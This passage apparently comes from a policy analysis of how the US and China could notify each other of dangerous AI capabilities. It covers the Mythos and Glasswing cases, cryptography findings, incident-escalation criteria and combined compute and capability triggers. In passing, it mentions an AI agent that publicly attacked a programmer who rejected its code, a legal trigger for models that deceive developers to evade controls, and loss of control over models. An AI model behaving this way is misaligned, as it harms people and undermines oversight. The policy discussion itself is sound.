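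Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an American model has crossed the threshold. She expects Washington to send a notice 80 per cent of the time if one has, and 40 per cent of the time if none has, either to boast or to frighten Chinese laboratories into slowing down. When a notice arrives, the chance that it is true is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

so she should still think it slightly more likely to be false. If she expected false notices only 5 per cent of the time, the figure would be 0.87.

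Public statements from China in 2026 suggest that such doubts are common there. On August 30 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster demanded that both sides together draw "a clear distinction" between real security threats and "mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later the Foreign Ministry called the American debate about AI danger "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that many in China took American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the US lead.

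A warning is more convincing when the sender also does something costly that makes sense only if the warning is true. Washington could urgently repair software in American hospitals as it sends the notice, and Chinese officials could observe some of those repairs. A developer could delay a profitable release, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what Claude Mythos Preview could do in attack and defence before it told the public about the model or launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The company did this voluntarily, even though the government had been trying to label it a supply chain risk. Defense One (2026) reports that the briefings included CAISI and the agency that protects civilian networks. Britain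 got briefings too, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

Everyone else learned on April 7, when Anthropic announced that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that about 50 organisations received access at first and soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which according to 9to5Mac (2026) included NATO and the South Korean company Samsung.

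No Chinese organisation took part, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, nevertheless call the April announcement the turning point for bilateral AI talks. Five weeks after the announcement, Trump and Xi agreed to launch the talks. The timing supports that judgement but does not prove it, because both leaders had other reasons to want something to announce.

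By August, Chinese officials saw Anthropic's Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and questioned why the company refused China access even for ordinary purposes, according to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. They were drafting possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, though they planned nothing immediate against Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasts this private fear with China's year-long campaign for open and cheap AI.

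So the announcement had two of the effects that theory predicts, a willingness to talk and preparations for a fight. A secret message from Washington might have produced less of both, because Chinese officials would have had to rely on a government's word. Instead, they had Anthropic's detailed public announcement and, within weeks, test results published by Britain's AISI. Refusing help can also cause resentment separately from the news itself, as this case shows. Chinese officials could read about the 10,000 flaws but could not use the model to look for others in Chinese software.

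China did get some protection anyway. When Glasswing's partners fix a flaw in open-source software, anyone can install the fix, including a Chinese hospital. But publishing the fix also discloses the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, so hospitals that update slowly are worse off until they install it.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked both companies to pause their research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported this in early December, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT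 reports* (2026).

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had limited who could see the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Foreign governments could therefore learn from the statement that weaknesses existed, while the details stayed with a restricted group.

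Green and Long's table leaves open what Washington should do next. A secret way to read a rival's messages may be unique, which favours concealment. But if the weakness is in a widely used encryption method, the repair could take years, which favours disclosure. American officials began a public search for encryption that would resist quantum computers in 2016, published the first standards in 2024 and expect the changeover to last until about 2035. Unlike a noisy Soviet submarine, weak encryption may also be a problem for the country that discovers it. If American banks use the same method as Chinese ones, every month of secrecy that helps the NSA also leaves those banks exposed to anyone else who finds the weakness.

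*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can count on discoveries staying within one country or a few laboratories. One precedent supports her. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack codes and kept it secret at the NSA's request, but two Israeli cryptographers published the same technique around 1990. Two AI companies have now reported weaknesses at about the same time, so another sixteen years of secrecy seems very unlikely.

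Theft can expose a secret even sooner. The NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many computers in British hospitals.

None of this means Washington should send Beijing the attack itself. Intelligence agencies record encrypted traffic they can't yet read, and fixing the encryption later doesn't protect messages already recorded. Chinese mathematicians would know where to look for a weakness even from a bare warning to abandon a certain method. In 2015 the NSA announced that it planned to move to quantum-resistant codes, and outside cryptographers spent months discussing whether it had secretly broken its existing ones. Careful disclosure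 would probably mean telling the people who maintain the codes first, and giving other governments a recommended replacement and a date for switching, but not the reason.

### Three versions of one message

Washington could tell Beijing about the pathogen model at three levels of detail. It could say only that an American model crossed the agreed biological threshold on November 3. It could add that science graduates completed seven of ten laboratory steps with the model's help, compared with three without it. Or it could also share the prompts, the tools and the mistakes that the model helped the graduates correct.

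| Content | What Beijing could do with it | Reason to doubt it | What Washington would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and date | Alert health officials and test Chinese models | No evidence | The fact that it is possible, and a clue to the pace of progress |
| Also the test result | Judge the urgency and compare its own models | Cannot repeat the test on a closed model | A measure of the American lead |
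| Also the method | Repeat the test on similar models and block the technique | Little, if the test works | The technique, which could leak to criminals |

The shortest message reveals little, but it is also the easiest to dismiss. A health ministry can't tell from the word "biological" whether to check its stocks of a particular medicine or do nothing. The second message reveals somewhat more and is much more useful, because it includes the size of the effect. By sending it, Washington mainly gives away how far ahead the developer is. It could limit that loss by leaving out the company's name and giving the score as a range.

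Including the method creates the same risk of a leak to criminals as explaining new scaffolding for a public model. A list of materials and orders to watch for would give Beijing nearly everything it could gain from the method. So for biology, the sender should almost always leave the method out.

Cyberattacks are different because defenders often need the details. They can't repair a flaw without knowing which program contains it. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and reported it privately to the volunteers who maintain it. They published a repair in December. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for not telling the ministry promptly. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within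 two days. If an American privately warns a Chinese software maker, the Chinese state will therefore probably know before a repair is ready. The safest order is to send the details to whoever can fix the program, then notify the rival government once a repair exists, or earlier if attacks have begun.

### Telling rivals or only allies

The United States could get many of the benefits of notification by telling only its allies. Allies run the same software and would suffer in the same pandemic, and they are less likely to use the news against the United States. The Glasswing list roughly follows this approach. Long points out that even among allies, governments have to decide who may know what. The United States shares some intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that it does not share with the rest of NATO.

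Secrets also get harder to keep as more organisations learn them. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Beijing would then learn of the capability late, from an intelligence report, and know that Washington had told others but not China. If Washington tells many allies, China may find out even if Washington doesn't tell it.

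MacCarthy and Schonander propose something between silence and a duty to notify. Technical experts from both governments would regularly share their methods for assessing and reducing risks, without bargaining over concessions, and might promise to contact each other about urgent events. The talks would not cover Chinese access to American models, since even defensive access is now "politically radioactive" in Washington, according to the analyst Paul Triolo. The exchange would also make each side more likely to believe the other's warnings, for the reasons Sheehan gives in favour of technical talks.

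The case for telling a rival is strongest for pathogens, where the sender gives up no usable weapon and an outbreak in China would endanger Americans. For hacking, it makes more sense to tell software makers and allies first, and Beijing after an agreed delay of days or weeks. Automated AI research is the hardest case, because a notice reveals the most about the sender's lead and might provoke sabotage. The two governments would probably do better to tell each other what they fear and what they would regard as a bid for dominance before either promises to report every advance in this area.

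## Can compute and capability triggers be combined in one agreement?

Washington and Beijing could use training computation to decide which models developers must test, and use the test results to decide what to tell each other. Researchers have recommended a similar division for domestic rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter, and capability thresholds to trigger extra safety measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes closer scrutiny and evaluations for any system trained past a "risky threshold" of computation. According to the paper, the burden on industry should be light, because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

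Published designs for warning others supply further parts of such a rule, though they differ on who should hear the warning.

### Who would tell whom

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and tells other developers, who stop work on similar models until they have suitable safeguards. The developer could tell them by email, by public announcement, or through an auditor that tests models for several companies. If American and Chinese companies both took part, a warning could pass between the two countries without either government sending it. Alaga and Schuett want the danger threshold to be very high because one failed test would halt work at several companies. The threshold can be lower for a notice that doesn't require anyone to stop work.

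O'Brien and colleagues propose a clearing house inside the US government. Developers, contractors and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to it, and its staff would pass the serious reports to agencies and companies able to respond. They estimate that an office of 15 people with a budget of about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. They recommend reporting deadlines but don't set any, and they cite the 72 hours that US law allows for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a precedent.

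Their list of options includes telling other governments, such as close intelligence partners. But the design depends partly on secrecy, because defenders have the time they need only while adversaries either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. In one of their scenarios, a company discovers a leap in hacking ability during training, and federal agencies help it find and repair flaws. Nobody warns the adversary, which builds a similar model a year later and achieves very little with it. Washington would need something like this office before it could notify Beijing, but the office's designers wanted to limit who learned about dangerous capabilities.

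Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, would have the United States and China communicate directly. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) describes a voluntary channel for urgent incidents, run by civilian agencies. The State Department and CAISI might host the American end, and China's Foreign Ministry and internet regulator the Chinese end. Calls on an existing military phone link require 48 hours' notice, which is too slow if an AI system is attacking hospitals. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026) proposes regular meetings to agree on definitions, exchange information, set up notification procedures and review past incidents. These would be modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at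 sea.

Neither proposal makes a test result a trigger, although the regular meetings could cover such results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats "capabilities of concern" as a subject for information sharing, separate from incident reporting. Elmgren and Koh draw on the same distinction and want their channel to be able to expand, so capability notices could be added later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most demanding design, a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. A government would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations to an international technical body before the run began, and include the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have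 to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, apart from special exemptions.

| Design | Trigger | Sender and receiver | Deadline | Required response | Would a rival state hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Developer or auditor to other developers | None | All pause similar work | Not from a government |
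| O’Brien and colleagues | Evidence of a dangerous capability | Finder to a US clearing house, then to defenders | Recommended but not set | Agencies and companies assess it and prepare | Only if Washington chose to tell it |
| Elmgren and Koh | An urgent incident | Each government to the other | None in hours | None | Yes |
| Godek and Elmgren | Regular meetings, and incidents | Each government to the other | Left to the dialogue | Consultation after an incident | Yes |
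| Scher and colleagues | A planned run above 10^22 operations | Government to an international body, which informs the US and China | Before training starts | Wait for both countries' inspectors | Yes |

The draft treaty already combines the two triggers. A large training run brings inspectors, and if they see "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to base the limits on capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. That is a good reason to use compute in a ban, which has to take effect before training. A notification agreement can wait until the model is tested, so it has less need to use compute as a proxy for capability.

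### Ten incidents and eight criteria

The channel that the two governments agreed to in September covers incidents, so it matters whether incident-based rules trigger warnings when they should. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight criteria to ten real incidents. Three criteria were whether AI was a cause, whether the incident was in scope, and whether it belonged on a short list that calls for immediate action. The other five were a pattern with earlier incidents, severe harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. Each incident could fall into one of three groups.

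| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate, because it needs international coordination | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian planting of disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert, because sharing information is enough | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
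| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; reported Israeli use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The proposed US-China channel might carry none of the five incidents in the top row. Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels, which excludes the espionage and both Russian operations. They also define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The deepfakes and the psychological harm built up over many images and conversations, so they fit that definition badly. The channel would still cover the emergencies it is meant for, such as criminals stealing a frontier model's weights.

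Gomez and colleagues also found that current laws mostly require reporting only after confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. All four categories of serious incident in the EU's AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

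Waiting for evidence of harm makes little sense when a developer can see the danger but not its result. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that if a company discovers its model weights were stolen, it is unlikely to see what the thieves do with them. Their framework therefore calls for immediate escalation when weights are stolen, when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or when a developer loses control of a model. They borrowed the idea from the WHO's list of diseases that always require notification.

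The stress test is small, and no independent panel checked the researchers' judgements. On their numerical scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the required severity in any single category, so those two results depended on how the team grouped many smaller harms.

All ten cases were incidents, which is a larger limit for capability notification. The company whose biologists found that its model helps with a pathogen has no user, victim or theft to report. Gomez and colleagues recognise that tests may reveal such dangers before release, but they apply their criteria to what happens once people are using a model. Under those criteria, the company's finding would not be reportable until a customer asked for help with a weapon and somebody detected the request.

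### A rule in two stages

A combined agreement could start with an early sign and require more information only if a test gave cause for concern.

| | Brief notice | Full notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned training run above 10^25 operations, or another agreed early sign | A score within the safety margin, or a crossing shown or not ruled out |
| Deadline | A month before a planned run, or a week after any other sign | 72 hours after the testers reach their finding |
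| Contents | A size range, and a date by which the tests will finish | The type of danger, a score range, the tools used and the strength of the evidence |
| Duty on the developer | Test before wider internal use or release, then every three months | Report to its own government at once |

Other early signs could include a sharp fall in pretraining loss or a credible warning from an outside tester. Training a new model on the answers of one that had already led to a full notice should also count, however little computation the new model used. The 72-hour deadline is roughly what New York's RAISE Act allows for reporting safety incidents, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

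If the tests found nothing, the government would report that in a closing message and list the tools and number of tokens the testers had used. This message would be easy to send and would partly solve the problem of silence, because Beijing would know that a model existed and when to expect an answer. If neither a full notice nor a closing message arrived by that date, Beijing would have a specific question to ask. It could also compare the number of brief notices with what it knew about American chips and power supplies.

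The brief notice also covers models that a company keeps for its own use. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, if governments cannot see into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends that developers report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks to their own governments, with legal protection for employees who speak up.

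Brief notices would reveal some large American training runs that Beijing would otherwise have missed. Reporting only that a run exceeds 10^25 operations, without its exact size or the company's name, would limit what Beijing learns. The two governments could also exchange lists quarterly, though some notices would then arrive after training had begun.

The full notice needs a test that both governments accept. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a way to derive common misuse thresholds from expected harm, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking, though important numbers in the calculation remain uncertain. For biology, it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon. The two governments could probably start with a shared hacking threshold and each use their own biological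 threshold for now.

Neither government has offered to accept duties like these, which go well beyond the technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose. The two governments might accept a first version in which each country writes the duty to test into its own law and officials send notices voluntarily through the incident channel. The EU's AI Act already does something similar. The United States would have to change more, because its testing is voluntary and, as Asia Society observes, no single American institution is clearly responsible for either model evaluation or talks with China about these risks. A voluntary arrangement would give Beijing fewer grounds for complaint if a notice never came, but the two governments would learn whether the notices were useful before making them compulsory.

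### Three models under three rules

This example uses three hypothetical models and a hacking test scored out of 100. The threshold is 50 and the safety margin is 15 points, so a score of 35 or higher requires a full notice.

A film company trains a video generator with 3 × 10^26 operations. It can't write working code and scores 2.

A start-up trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations, mostly on a stronger model's answers, and publishes the weights. The model would score 58 on a competently run hacking test, but the start-up never runs one. An independent researcher publishes that score five months after release.

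A large developer trains an office assistant with 6 × 10^25 operations. The assistant scores 30 at release. New scaffolding raises the score to 41 in month two, and another improvement raises it to 54 in month seven. In month nine, outsiders announce that the assistant has crossed the capability threshold.

The compute-only rule requires notice a month before any run above 10^25 operations. The capability-only rule requires a government to report any known score of 35 or more, but developers choose what to test and when. The combined rule, described above, uses training computation as its only early sign.

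| | Compute only | Capability only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Notice before training | No notice | Brief notice before training, closing message before release |
| Small model | No notice | Notice in month 5 | Full notice in month 5 |
| Office assistant | Notice before training | Notice in month 9 | Brief notice before training, full notice in month 3 |
| What the other government misses | The small model, and any sign that the assistant is dangerous | The small model's first five months, and the assistant's danger until two months after the crossing | The small model's first five months |

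Under the compute-only rule, Beijing would receive two notices that looked much the same, one about a harmless film tool and one about a model that would later be able to hack. It would receive no notice about the small model. The capability-only rule avoids the pointless notice about the film tool, but the timing of its notices depends on when someone happens to run a test.

The combined rule works best in the case of the assistant. Its developer has to test again in month three and reports a score of 41, so Beijing hears four months before the crossing and six months before the outsiders' announcement. Most of this advance warning comes from testing every three months, which a capability-only agreement could also require. But its drafters would then have to specify which models developers must keep testing. Training computation is an easy way to choose them, and a government can partly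 check whether its rival has left any out.

For the small model, the combined rule is no better than the capability-only one, because nothing prompts the start-up to test. Suppose the agreement also counted training on a reported model's answers as an early sign, and the start-up had used such a model. An honest start-up would then have to test before publishing the weights, and Beijing would hear about the score of 58 before anyone could download them, five months earlier. This depends on the start-up admitting where its training data came from, and Chinese companies accused of copying American models in this way would be unlikely to volunteer that information. The developer of the stronger model might notice unusual use by one customer and tell its government, which could then ask questions through the channel.

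### What would still go unreported

Testing every three months can detect a crossing too late. If a single improvement had taken the assistant from 30 to 54 in month four, the developer would not have found that it had crossed the threshold until month six, and attackers would have had two months to use it. Monthly hacking tests would shorten the delay, but biological trials take too long to repeat that often.

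A weak test can also produce a false closing message, which may do more harm than no message. Officials in Beijing might stop looking for dangerous capabilities themselves if they read that American testers had found none. The agreement would therefore still need minimum testing standards and penalties.

Some large runs would also remain hidden. A government could use an exemption for military models, or a developer could spread a run across several sites and report none of them.

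The most serious remaining failure is that a small model could go untested. Drafters could lower the compute threshold, but published proposals differ widely on how far. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. In those four, the thresholds for oversight range from 10^22 to 10^25 operations, and the thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27. The start-up's model, at 5 × 10^24, would be illegal under the strictest of the four and need no approval under the other three.

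A single threshold forces drafters to choose between missing such models and requiring expensive tests on hundreds of harmless ones. They could instead set a lower threshold for cheap tests. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Running the hacking test on 100 models four times a year, at the roughly $3,500 estimated earlier for seventy tasks, would cost

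100 × 4 × $3,500 = $1.4 million

Even with five times as many models, the cost would be $7 million, less than the annual budget O'Brien and colleagues proposed for their clearing house. Under this rule, the start-up would have found the score of 58 before release, whether or not it admitted copying another model.

Biology needs an extra step, because a proper trial with people is too expensive to run on every small model. Developers could start with written questions to rule out the weakest models. Suppose 5 of 500 small models are dangerous, and the questions flag 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the rest. Testers would then have to examine

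0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 495 = 54

models carefully instead of 500, and would on average miss one dangerous model every two years if 500 new ones appeared annually.

The lower threshold would have to keep falling as training methods improved, and eventually governments could no longer find the developers it covered. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, which are common in data centres, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Renting them at $3 an hour per chip would cost around $8,000. Models trained on that scale seemed harmless in 2025, but thousands of people can afford to train one, and few of them would know that an agreement applied to them.

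Sites where people share models could catch some of these. Hugging Face, for example, could run the hacking test on popular uploads and report high scores to the government of the country where the developer is based, or where the site is based if the developer is anonymous. A criminal group that trained a small model for its own use would not upload it. Both governments would probably learn of that model from the first attack that used it, and would then need the incident channel.
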